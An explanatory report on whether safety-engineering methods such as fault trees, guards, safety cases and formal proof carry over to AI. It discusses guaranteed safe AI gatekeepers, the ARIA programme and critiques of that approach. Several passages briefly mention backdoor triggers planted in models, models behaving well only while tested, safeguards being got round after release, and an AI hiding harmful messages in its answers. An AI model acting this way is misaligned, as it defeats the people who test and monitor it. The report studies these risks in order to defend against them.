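# From safety filters to formal safety methods in engineering, and whether the lessons apply to AI

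## What filters, specifications and proofs are in safety engineering

Safety engineering tries to keep machines, plants and software from harming people, property or the environment. It developed mostly in industries where one failure can kill many people, such as aviation, nuclear power and the railways. In a popular account of its history, engineers at first learned from accidents and added checks to prevent repeats. Later they wrote down in advance what a system must never do, and showed before anyone used it that it would not. This report asks whether engineering really became safe by replacing after-the-fact checks with specification and proof and, if so, whether the builders of artificial intelligence (AI) could do the same.

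A filter is a check that blocks or corrects a harmful state or output once it has begun to form. Engineers often add one after a failure. A specification is a precise statement of how a system must behave, and a proof is a mathematical argument that the system meets its specification in every case that a model of the system allows. None of these makes a system absolutely safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk falls below what society will tolerate. That level depends on how the system is used. For example, people accept more risk from an aircraft on military duty than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers.

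### From fly-fix-fly to system safety

Before the 1940s, designers dealt with obvious hazards during design and corrected the rest as they turned up. In aviation this became known as "fly-fix-fly". *History of System Safety* (Braman, 2018) describes designing an aircraft with the best knowledge available, flying it until it crashed, fixing it and flying it again. The method worked best with low, slow aircraft, according to O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter. Nuclear weapons and spacecraft had to be "first-time safe" because an accident was not an acceptable way to discover a fault.

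Four of the US Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within eighteen months of the missiles entering service. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) notes that the Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but these missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to design, operations and management. Each engineer had been responsible for the reliability of one component, and many problems at the interfaces between components went unnoticed. The response was system safety, a planned search for hazards from the earliest design concept until disposal. Minuteman, another nuclear missile, was the first weapon whose contract required such a programme.

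The idea of system safety predates the Air Force's ballistic missiles. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) traces it to two papers from 1946. In one of them, William Stieglitz argued that "safety must be designed and built into airplanes", as stability and performance already were. The Air Force issued a system-wide safety specification for ballistic missiles in 1962 and extended it to aircraft, spacecraft and electronics in 1963. MIL-STD-882 followed in July 1969 as a standard for all the US armed services, covering a system's whole life. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* is still current, in revision E, and still aims to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk from the rest.

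Minuteman was also the first successful application of the fault tree, which Bell Telephone Laboratories had conceived in 1962. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* explains that the analyst picks the one event that must not happen and works backwards through its possible causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all be present together. In Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written for Minuteman, the top event in the sample tree is an inadvertent launch, meaning at least that the silo cover comes off and the first stage ignites. Three branches lead to it: something wrongly starts the launch sequence, random failures imitate the launch steps without any sequence, or the two combine.

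Analysts can calculate the probability of the event at the top of the fault tree from the failure rates of the events at the bottom. That probability depends on their assumptions. Boeing's ground rules had contractors assume that failures occur at random, and take as their baseline a system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated".

The Air Force handbook presents this approach as a replacement for checks, with "identify-analyze-control" in place of fly-fix-fly. But the 1962 specification kept checks as a lower priority. It called for minimizing hazards through design first, then using safety devices, then warning devices, and finally special procedures. The approach also involved little proof, since a fault tree is a systematic search with some arithmetic. Leveson strongly prefers building safety into a design to adding protection once the design is finished. She also prefers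 qualitative judgement to numbers in the early stages and thinks fault trees are poorly suited to software-heavy systems.

The results look good, but the evidence is limited. According to the handbook, Air Force accidents fell from over 10 per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-1950s to under 2 in the late 1980s. Two Navy fighters allow a closer comparison. Through 1981, the F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 hours, compared with 5.77 for the F-14, whose airframe had such a programme. The handbook's caveat is that the F-14 was also a newer design, came from a different contractor and flew in different conditions.

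### A train whose doors must stay shut

The remaining terms are easier to learn from a simple example. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) works through a simplified controller for train doors, which must never be open while the train is moving.

A *hazard* is a state of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, here a moving train with an open door. The hazard exists even if nobody falls out. A *safety requirement* states what must not happen in the world, or how rarely it may happen (civil aviation sets numerical limits). Here, the requirement is that no door is open while the train moves. The *specification* states what the controller must do to meet the requirement: open the doors only if the speed sensor reads zero, and start the train only if every door sensor reads "closed". Many problems arise because the specification relies on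 sensor readings, which may not match the actual state of the train and its doors.

*Verification* means showing that the system meets its specification. *Validation* means showing that the requirements and the specification are the right ones for the real world. Gleirscher and Carlan's requirements for a train door controller show why both are necessary. The controller must lock the doors while the train is moving and let people open them by hand once it has stopped in an emergency. A controller that never opened the doors would meet the locking rule but trap everyone on board in a fire. Leveson's example of the same problem is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that was lost even though every component worked as specified. The fault lay in how signals from the landing legs interacted with the software that shut down the descent engines.

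### What a test covers, what a proof covers, and what neither does

Two facts describe the train, whether it is moving and whether its doors are open, and they give four states.

| State | Allowed? | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped, doors closed | Yes | Open the doors, or start |
| Stopped, doors open | Yes | Close the doors |
| Moving, doors closed | Yes | Stop |
| Moving, doors open | Never | None: no move may lead here |

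Suppose the controller accepts four commands: open, close, start and stop. To test it, an engineer might send "open, close, start, open, stop" and check that the second "open" does nothing. A pass is good evidence that the controller handles that sequence correctly, but there are about 1.1 trillion (4²⁰) sequences of twenty commands, more than anyone will test.

A proof instead checks each of the three allowed states with each of the four commands, which makes twelve cases. In four of them the train makes a permitted move. In two the controller refuses a command, either to start with the doors open or to open them while moving. In the other six nothing changes, as when a stopped train receives "stop". No case ends in the forbidden state. Since the train begins in an allowed state, stopped with its doors closed, it stays in allowed states however many commands it receives. Logicians call a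 property that survives every step an invariant, and an argument of this sort is *formal verification*.

A tester could also try all twelve cases, but real controllers have more. A train that is either moving or stopped, with twenty doors that open separately, has 2²¹ states, about two million, and a timer would add more. The proof for this train is hardly any longer, because the same reasoning applies to each door.

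The proof does need a *world model*, a description of the environment and of how the system affects it. The model above assumes that a door is closed whenever its sensor reads "closed", that doors stay put unless the controller moves them, and that commands arrive one at a time. Together with the hardware and the program that checks the proof, such assumptions form the *trusted base*, everything the proof takes for granted. A test exercises real doors and real wiring, so it can reveal a fault that the model leaves out, but only if the fault is present during the test. Neither the proof nor the test would catch a door sensor that works throughout testing and breaks the following spring.

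On 22 August 2019 a train in Essex ran for 16 miles, at speeds of up to around 80 mph, with a door open. The door had been open for about 23 minutes when a passenger told the driver, according to the official notice, *Passenger train door open in traffic*. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), whose findings are summarised in *UK Passengers Travel Between Shenfield & Hockley with Rail Coach Door Open* (Napier-Sewell, 2020), found that two screws had worked loose and dropped out, leaving one leaf of the door detached from its drive. The safety circuit took its reading from a rod in the drive mechanism. Because the rod had moved to "closed", the driver saw a signal that all the doors were shut, and the train was able to leave. The control logic had worked correctly, so a correct proof of it would not have protected the passengers. In another case, described in RAIB's *Train door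 incident near Desborough* (2007), the immediate cause was a malfunction in the switch that detects whether the door is locked.

Engineers can include a broken sensor in the model once they have thought of it. Gleirscher and Carlan's fault tree for "train departs with open doors" contains a path with an AND gate, which requires both the optical encoder that tracks the door and the additional infrared sensors to be faulty. Suppose, for illustration, that each failed independently on one departure in a thousand. Both would then fail on one in a million. If damp or a careless refit could disable both, the probabilities could not be multiplied this way, a complication that Gleirscher and Carlan set aside for simplicity. An engineer could likewise prove that no single sensor fault lets the train leave with a door open. This theorem is stronger than the old one, but it assumes that the two sensors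 don't fail together.

### Two meanings of "reactive"

Critics of filters often call them reactive. This can mean that someone added the filter after an accident, or that the filter acts while the system is operating. A filter can be reactive in one sense but not the other.

RAIB's *Train door incident on the West Coast Main Line, 19 July 2011* (2011) describes a run-time check built into the design of the Pendolino, a fast British train. The train cannot draw power or release its brakes unless the doors are closed, and if a door opens while it is moving, the power cuts out and the brakes come on. In this incident a door slid open at 109 mph. The brakes applied at once and the train stopped 43 seconds later, after 0.7 miles. The train manager, who had been checking the door, had to grab a handrail to avoid falling out. Afterwards the operator forbade staff to lock a door out of use while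 the train was moving. The run-time check was designed in advance to react to an open door, while the staff rule was a response to the accident that works entirely by prevention.

A component like the Pendolino's door circuit is a *guard*: a simple, separately built part that checks a complex one while it runs and can stop it. A guard is a filter with its own specification, so engineers can verify it formally. They might prove, for example, that the brakes come on within a fixed time whenever a sensor reads "open" on a moving train. This guarantee is weaker than the invariant because it limits how long the train spends in the forbidden state (43 seconds for the Pendolino) but doesn't keep the train out of it.

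Guards also have gaps, some of them deliberate. The Pendolino's doors have a manual lock that bypasses the door sensors so that a train with a damaged door can still move. On that July evening, the crew had left Euston with the faulty door locked but not fully closed. Boeing's guide to fault trees describes a simpler case, in which a safety monitor has already failed when the part it monitors breaks.

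Engineers therefore usually build *defence in depth*, several layers of protection arranged so that no single failure causes disaster. A *safety case* gathers the hazard analysis, tests, proofs and maintenance plans into one structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use matters because, as the National Academies committee observes, the approach relies on the system working in surroundings like those its designers considered.

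### What protects users of language models today

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it produces a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers train the model by having a computer adjust these numbers over a vast body of text until the predictions improve. Running the model repeatedly, with each chosen word added to the text, can produce an essay, a computer program or commands for other software to carry out. Nobody writes the rules that lead from input to output, and there is no table of states to check case by case.

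Developers combine several methods to make such a model safer. After it has learned to predict the next word, they train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings from people or other models, to make it more helpful and more likely to refuse dangerous requests. They write rules of behaviour, sometimes very long ones, and use them both in training and as standing instructions to the finished model. They add classifiers, separate programs that are usually trained models themselves, to read the user's request or the model's answer and block what looks dangerous, though classifiers miss some dangerous content. They also use *red-teaming*, in which people or other programs try to make the system misbehave so that the developer can fix the problems they find.

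Many AI safety measures have counterparts in the train example. Classifiers are filters that act at run time, but one hardly counts as a guard if its only specification is a set of examples marked "dangerous" and "harmless". Rules of behaviour resemble a specification but are mostly requirements. "Do not help anyone build a weapon" concerns what happens in the world, and turning it into a condition on strings of words is far harder than wiring up a door sensor. Red-teaming is testing in which an opponent chooses the sequences, and the repairs that follow are close to fly-fix-fly. Training comes closest to what Leveson means by building safety in, because it changes the system itself, but it doesn't demonstrate what the system will never do.

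People hold three main views about what the builders of such models should learn from engineering's history. The first is that developers should specify what an AI system must never do, and release it only with a proof, based on an explicit world model, that it will not do those things. The second is that proof was a small part of what made engineering safe, and that AI needs the whole process, including hazard analysis, independent guards, safety cases and outside inspection. The third, sceptical view is that engineers developed these methods for machines with a fixed purpose and familiar surroundings, and that the methods do not carry over to a general-purpose model, which has neither.

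## The view that AI should carry proofs of safety

People who want AI systems to carry proofs of safety worry mainly about opponents. Someone who wants to misuse an AI system will search for whatever its testers missed, and a capable system with aims of its own might do the same, whereas a train door doesn't look for ways to fool its sensor. The boldest version of the argument is in *Provably Safe Systems*, by the physicist Tegmark and the AI researcher Omohundro (2023). It argues that proof is probably the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's or broader.

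### What no opponent can do

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. An intelligent system may well be able to manipulate people's beliefs or manufacture evidence that it is safe, but people can rely on a proof without trusting its author. Finding a proof can be very hard, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. The checker for Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI they distrust write both a program and its proof without making the AI part of the trusted base, as long as it doesn't write the checker.

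Tegmark and Omohundro build a very ambitious plan on this. They want powerful chips to run only *proof-carrying code*, an idea from the 1990s in which software comes with a proof that it meets its specification. In their example, a terrorist group tries to use AI to make and spread a virus. The design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans, the DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones would not take off to disperse it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the verified software won't be neural networks, the kind of trained model behind today's chatbots, because the networks' inner workings look too messy to verify. Neural networks would do the learning, and other tools would turn what they learned into ordinary code.

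Their argument that this is the "only path" rests partly on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that holds in every situation a set of assumptions allows can be proved from those assumptions. They reason that, because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property with no proof must be possible to violate, and a powerful AI may find out how. This reasoning is correct for a fully described machine like the train controller, where a property either holds in all twelve cases or fails in at least one. It is less convincing for real systems, because an incomplete description can leave a property unprovable even though the actual machine never violates it, and a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find. A missing proof is therefore a reason to doubt that a system is safe, but it doesn't establish that the safety property can be violated.

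### What testing leaves open

The following year, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, made a more cautious version of the argument. It accepts that red-teaming finds real failures but objects that this testing gives no measure of the failures it missed. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone involved in training a model could plant a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find without already knowing it. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

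Failure rates estimated from testing depend on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. Even this is generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a better than one in three chance of covering that distance without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. The estimate also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers might start to behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

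Aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices must pass strict safety certification before use. Dalrymple and colleagues expect some AI systems to become at least as dangerous, and conclude that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, rather than others having to show that they are dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro make a similar comparison with new medicines, which companies must show to be safe before the US regulator allows their sale.

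These comparisons support a duty to show safety before use. They offer less support for requiring mathematical proof, because the evidence for a new medicine comes mostly from clinical trials, which are tests. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a developer's case to rest on "either or both empirical and theoretical arguments". They expect theory to become necessary as models grow more capable, because the assumptions behind tests become harder to defend.

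### Did theory make bridges safe?

Their historical evidence comes from bridges. They write that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade, which would be a more than sixtyfold reduction.

The 25% comes from a footnote in David McCullough's history of the Brooklyn Bridge, which a blog post, *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870’s* (2020), quotes in full. McCullough wrote that about forty bridges a year fell in the 1870s, "or about one out of every four built". This seems to compare the number of bridges that fell with the number built, rather than track how many bridges built in the 1870s survived. The worst collapse of the decade, at Ashtabula, Ohio, in 1876, involved a bridge that was eleven years old. The counts are also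 rough. McCullough put the total for the 1880s at some 200, whereas the engineer George Vose wrote in 1887 that at least forty bridges fell each year.

The modern figure looks about right. *Identifying Characteristics of Bridges Vulnerable to Hydraulic Hazards Using Bridge Failure Data* (Wirkijowski and Moon, 2020) reports an estimate by Cook and colleagues that floods and other effects of water destroy about 0.15% of US bridges per decade. Water accounts for over half of recorded failures, so the total would be 0.3% or less, although the main database relies on voluntary reports and has many gaps. But this is a share of all standing bridges, so it isn't comparable with a share of new ones.

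Bridges have surely become much safer since the 1870s, but it is unclear whether theory was the reason. In *Bridge Disasters in America*, Vose blamed failures on dishonest builders, ignorant officials and the complete absence of public control. He thought efficient inspection would have caught nearly all the defects, and that working out the size of each part was already "a matter of the very simplest computation". Cook and colleagues, who are also the source of the 0.4% figure, found that changes in design specifications and maintenance rules had made no significant difference to failure rates. Their data come from recent decades and can't settle what happened in the nineteenth century, but they don't support the claim that theory made bridges safer. If Vose was right, the history of bridges supports the case for inspection more than the case for proofs.

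### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term *guaranteed safe AI* for AI that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which establishes that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The world model allows the specification to restrict the effects of the AI's outputs, and not only the outputs themselves, such as the words it produces or the signals it sends.

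*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British research programme, gives a specification of this sort, which requires the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing to be below one in 10,000. Somebody also has to define "harmed".

Each part can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

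| Part | A weak form | An intermediate form | A very strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited | A model with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of a panel of judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | A complete account of everything people might want |
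| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

The important difference for a verifier is whether it estimates the probability of failure or proves a bound on it. Tests give an estimate, which may be too low. A search that would eventually cover every input becomes more trustworthy the longer it runs, but at any point it may still have missed an input that causes failure. It gives a strong guarantee once there is a formula for how much remains unsearched. A *sound bound* is better still, because it proves that the probability of failure is no higher than, for example, 1%. When the bound is zero, the result is a proof in the everyday sense. All of these guarantees depend on the world model, as the proof for the train doors did.

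### A tank that must stay below 50 °C

No world model is exact, but a model used for a safety guarantee only has to make a range of predictions that always includes what really happens. Such a model is called a *sound over-approximation*. Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen authors, illustrates this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* with a model that predicts only that a temperature will be less than 50.

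Suppose that an AI controls the heater of a tank that must stay below 50 °C, and that each of its actions is a burst of heating. The real effect of a burst depends on how full the tank is, on the weather and on the age of the heater. The world model leaves all of this out and makes just two assumptions: one burst adds at most 2 °C, and the tank doesn't warm up while the heater is off. If T is the current temperature, the verifier permits a burst only when

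T + 2 < 50.

At 45 °C the worst outcome is 47 °C, so the verifier permits the burst. It also permits a burst at 47.9 °C, where the worst outcome is 49.9 °C. At 48 °C the tank could reach exactly 50 °C, so the verifier refuses and the heater stays off. A tank that starts below 50 °C will therefore stay below that temperature through any sequence of requests. This is an invariant, like the one for the train doors, and the proof doesn't depend on how the AI works or why it makes its requests.

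The verifier also rejects some safe actions. At 48.5 °C it refuses a burst that would have added only half a degree. A cruder model, with a limit of 10 °C per burst, would still be sound, but it would stop all heating from 40 °C upwards. Underestimating the heating is the dangerous error. If a burst can actually add 2.5 °C, the verifier will permit one at 47.8 °C and the tank may reach 50.3 °C, even though every step of the proof is correct. An engineer who knows that the thermometer can be wrong by half a degree can include this in the model, so that the verifier refuses bursts from a reading of 47.5 °C.

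Ammann accepts the same drawback in a far harder case, screening DNA orders for dangerous viruses. Predicting exactly how ill a virus would make somebody is hopeless, so she proposes checking whether any protein the virus codes for could help it enter a human cell, by modelling each one against every protein on the cell's surface. Rejecting everything that might get in would also block some useful gene therapies.

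Dalrymple and colleagues treat doubts about the model itself as one more probability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99% over ten steps but only about 37% over a thousand. This decline is one reason to approve an AI system for a limited period and then verify it again. However, ε is hard to determine, and no proof can establish its value.

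### The gatekeeper and its backup

Under this approach, the AI's outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a *gatekeeper*. In his plan, AI helps human experts write the world model and the specification, and people review every change. AI also searches for the proofs, which a small, formally verified checker accepts or rejects. The proof can cover an entire controller before deployment, or the verifier can check each action as the controller runs, as with the tank.

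Refusing an action is only enough if doing nothing is safe. Switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would not be. Suppose that the tank contains a chemical reaction that gives off heat of its own, so that leaving the heater off no longer keeps the temperature down. The designers add a simple backup controller that opens a cooling valve. The cooling takes a moment to work, and the temperature may rise by another 1 °C before it starts to fall. An action by the AI still adds at most 2 °C, including the heat from the reaction. Before each action, the verifier now has to establish that the backup could still rescue the tank afterwards:

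T + 2 + 1 < 50.

The verifier permits the action at 46.9 °C. In the worst case, the temperature then reaches 48.9 °C, the verifier rejects the next action, and the backup takes over, with the temperature peaking at 49.9 °C. At 47 °C or above, the backup takes over immediately. It also takes over if the verifier runs out of time, which is safe because the previous check has already shown that the backup can keep the temperature safe.

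Dalrymple calls this design a "black-box simplex architecture". Ammann points out that the verifier needs to check only a step or two ahead, so nobody has to predict what a complex AI will do over a month. The design relies mostly on the backup controller, which can be simple because it only has to bring the system to a safe state.

The leading advocates of proof would keep run-time checks, since a gatekeeper that checks each action is a guard, like the Pendolino's door circuit. Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that compare sensor readings with the world model and switch control to the backup when the two disagree, and they recommend defence in depth. Unlike the classifiers around today's chatbots, their gatekeeper has a precise specification and a model connecting actions with their consequences.

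An AI that must prove its answers are acceptable might still hide a harmful message inside one. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, and this choice conveys at most one bit of information. Many useful tasks have more than one good answer, and for those she suggests a looser cap on how much information the AI's choice can convey.

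Ammann considers the approach suitable for electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, but not for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Tegmark and Omohundro raised the prospect of proofs that an AI never lies and never invents bioweapons. Ammann largely gives up that goal for general conversation, though she thinks many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses. Some critics doubt that adequate world models are possible even for the physical systems she lists.

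### How the ARIA programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, set out to build a working gatekeeper. According to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), ARIA announced the plan in April 2024 and compared the guarantees it wanted with safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme's budget is £59m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, divided the work into three parts: tools for writing models, specifications and proofs; machine learning to train AI systems that could use those tools and pass verification; and applications. He wanted at least one demonstration of an AI system that performed better than existing operations in a field such as grid balancing and carried a guarantee.

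Dalrymple's larger hope was that, if gatekeepers worked, governments and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only inside them until the world had adequate defences against rogue systems. A proof would help because rivals can check it without trusting one another. Using what he described as a simplified model, he calculated that the agreement could hold if the wait was shorter than fifteen years and AI inside gatekeepers delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

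In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand, shortly before applications for its main phase were due to close. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. Many of the abilities he had planned to fund now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and he would probably have selected no team. He proposed a formally verified firewall as the new showpiece. It would protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires and now use the internet. ARIA said its conviction in the original vision was "unchanged".

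In 2026, ARIA cancelled a planned call for projects in which AI would control physical systems, and shifted its applications work towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. In May the programme published a second thesis, titled *Safeguarded AI* like the first. In it, Ammann moves the £18m earmarked for machine learning, about 30% of the budget, into the tools. She thinks timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with software that AI agents write and prove correct.

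These events set back the political plan, but they are not evidence that gatekeepers fail. ARIA did not build one for a power grid and see it fail, and it dropped the machine-learning strand because AI was advancing too quickly. When ARIA explained the cancelled call, it wrote that events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI, useful for both good and harm, might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI that someone has put behind it. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs even wider cooperation, since every maker of sufficiently powerful chips would have to block code that lacked a proof.

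The new thesis also shifts the priority from guarantees about what an AI does in the world to guarantees about the code it writes. A firewall can be specified much more clearly than "harm", and a proof about its code remains valid even if the AI that wrote the code is untrustworthy. But verifying a firewall does little to show whether an AI system running a grid will behave safely. Ammann hopes to return to such systems as the tools mature, and her thesis still describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup. A few earlier projects on physical systems continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. But because the larger call was cancelled, the programme may well reach its end in late 2027 without the demonstration that Dalrymple first proposed.

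## The view that the lesson is the whole safety process, not proof

Passenger aircraft, which advocates of proof cite as the standard AI should meet, reached that standard with very little proof of their software. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the industry relies mainly on code reviews, testing and static analysis (software that looks for errors in code without running it). They trace the accidents to faulty requirements, as in the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Bloomfield and Rushby were among the first to propose structured safety cases, and both were writing about the safety of AI software in 1988. They want AI developers to copy engineers' whole process of finding hazards, setting requirements and arguing that a system is safe, with proof as one of several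 tools.

### Eight steps from the environment to the safety case

Bloomfield and Rushby set out a simplified version of the process. An autopilot serves as the example.

1. Describe the environment, or world model. For an autopilot this includes the aircraft, the weather, the crew, and the sensors and how often they fail.
2. Write the system requirements, which state what the autopilot should achieve, such as holding the aircraft's altitude within a certain range. They don't say how.
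3. Analyse the hazards by looking for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
4. Write the safety requirements, including tolerable failure rates. In a civil aircraft, no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Validate the requirements by checking that they deal with every hazard. Engineers who add a fire-suppression system to protect the electronics must now ask what happens if that system fails, so they go back to step 3.
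6. Write the specification, which says how the autopilot will work. Anyone who notices a new danger at this stage reports it, and the earlier steps may start again.
7. Build the system and verify that it satisfies the safety requirements. Engineers can do this by proof, by a combination of weaker methods, or with a guard.
8. Assemble the safety case, which argues that the first seven steps give enough reason to put the aircraft into service.

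### What guaranteed safe AI leaves out

Bloomfield and Rushby match the world model, safety specification and verifier of guaranteed safe AI to steps 1, 4 and 7, and object that the proposal leaves out the other five. They worry most about the omission of hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall safety case, which they consider the most important steps in the process, the hardest, and the most likely to fail.

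In the heated tank example from the previous section, the verifier keeps the temperature below 50 °C. Suppose that the liquid sets solid below 20 °C and blocks an outlet pipe. A verifier that refused all heating would satisfy its specification while the liquid solidified and blocked the pipe, and proving the upper limit would not show that the tank needed a lower one. Somebody has to ask what else could go wrong with the tank (step 3) and then check the list of limits against the answers (step 5).

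Bloomfield and Rushby's criticism is partly about emphasis. They allow that the missing steps may be implicit in the proposal, and Dalrymple's plan does have human experts write the specification and review every change. But they argue that engineers list these steps separately for good reason. They criticize other safety frameworks much more strongly. Apart from guaranteed safe AI, none of the company or national frameworks they had examined discussed how to specify a system or build guards around a weak component. Those frameworks relied on red-teaming and on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

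The aviation record isn't conclusive. Johnson and Holloway, of the University of Glasgow and NASA, accept that many software failures stem from poor requirements, but they warn that investigators often struggle to tell a bad requirement from a fault elsewhere in development. After almost any accident, somebody can think of a rule that would have prevented it and call its absence a requirements error. The record also comes from programs that people wrote and other people could read. Slow, expensive but elementary verification was enough for those programs, but it may well not be enough for a neural network, where step 7 could turn out to be the weakest.

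### Accidents in which nothing broke

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has studied hundreds of accident reports over some forty years and thinks engineers often misunderstand what an accident is. Traditional methods treat it as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts, and fragments injure somebody. Engineers can break the chain by putting a barrier between any two links.

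*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents that don't fit this picture. In one, an aircraft landed on a very wet runway. Thrust reversers help slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in flight, so the designers programmed the software to block them until signals such as wheel load and wheel speed showed that the aircraft had landed. The wheels skimmed over the water, so the software never received those signals and kept the reversers blocked, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. No part had failed, and the check that blocked the reversers was there for safety.

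Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller can be a person, a program or a whole organisation. It acts on a process, receives feedback, and relies on a model of the process's state. The most common reason for an unsafe action is that this model no longer matches reality, as when the software registered the aircraft as still in the air after it had landed. Leveson also counts regulation, maintenance and company culture as forms of control, so an investigation covers these as well as the software and the pilot.

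Her method of hazard analysis, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), has four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept, then the hazards that could lead to them. Turning each hazard round gives a constraint: "aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart". The handbook advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the point is to say what unsafe means.
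2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback comes back.
3. They go through every control action and ask when it would be dangerous. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four possibilities: a controller may take a wrong action, fail to take a necessary one, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long or too short a time.
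4. They look for reasons why each dangerous action might occur, and why a correct action might have no effect.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) applies STPA to the Mars Polar Lander. The loss is a crash, and the dangerous action is shutting off the engines in mid-air. The computer could do this if its process model wrongly showed that the craft had landed, and vibration from the unfolding legs could cause that error by producing a false touchdown signal. Analysts who found this path before launch could have required the software to discard touchdown signals received while the legs were unfolding.

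According to the handbook, STPA cost less than older methods in comparisons and found every accident scenario they did, plus many more. For details, it cites presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method, so independent evidence would be welcome. Finding more scenarios also doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

Leveson doubts that testing, redundancy or formal methods can assure complex software. Testers can't test every state of the system that warns airliners of a possible collision, which by one estimate has 10⁴⁰ of them. Redundancy works well for parts that wear out independently, but a second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby think that separately written versions probably make a system safer, but that nobody can simply assume they will fail independently. Leveson argues that formal verification only shows that two formal descriptions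 agree. It can't show that the requirements were right, and nobody has a complete mathematical model of a power station and the people who run it. She says that formal verification would have prevented none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen.

That is a serious objection to relying on proof alone, but it doesn't answer the proof advocates' worry about attackers. Attackers search for rare coding errors that would otherwise cause an accident only by bad luck, so accident records may understate how much coding errors matter when someone wants the system to fail.

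### Why regulators don't certify software on its own

Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applies Leveson's ideas to AI, including the idea that a reliable component is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives an example of each. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation copes because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Face recognition can work perfectly and still do grave harm if the people using it want to persecute a minority.

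In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities used a risk classification system in a process that wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the system relied on illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not account for the harm a false accusation does to a family. A more accurate classifier might have led to fewer false accusations, but the families still wrongly accused would have needed something outside the classifier, such as a proper way to contest the decision.

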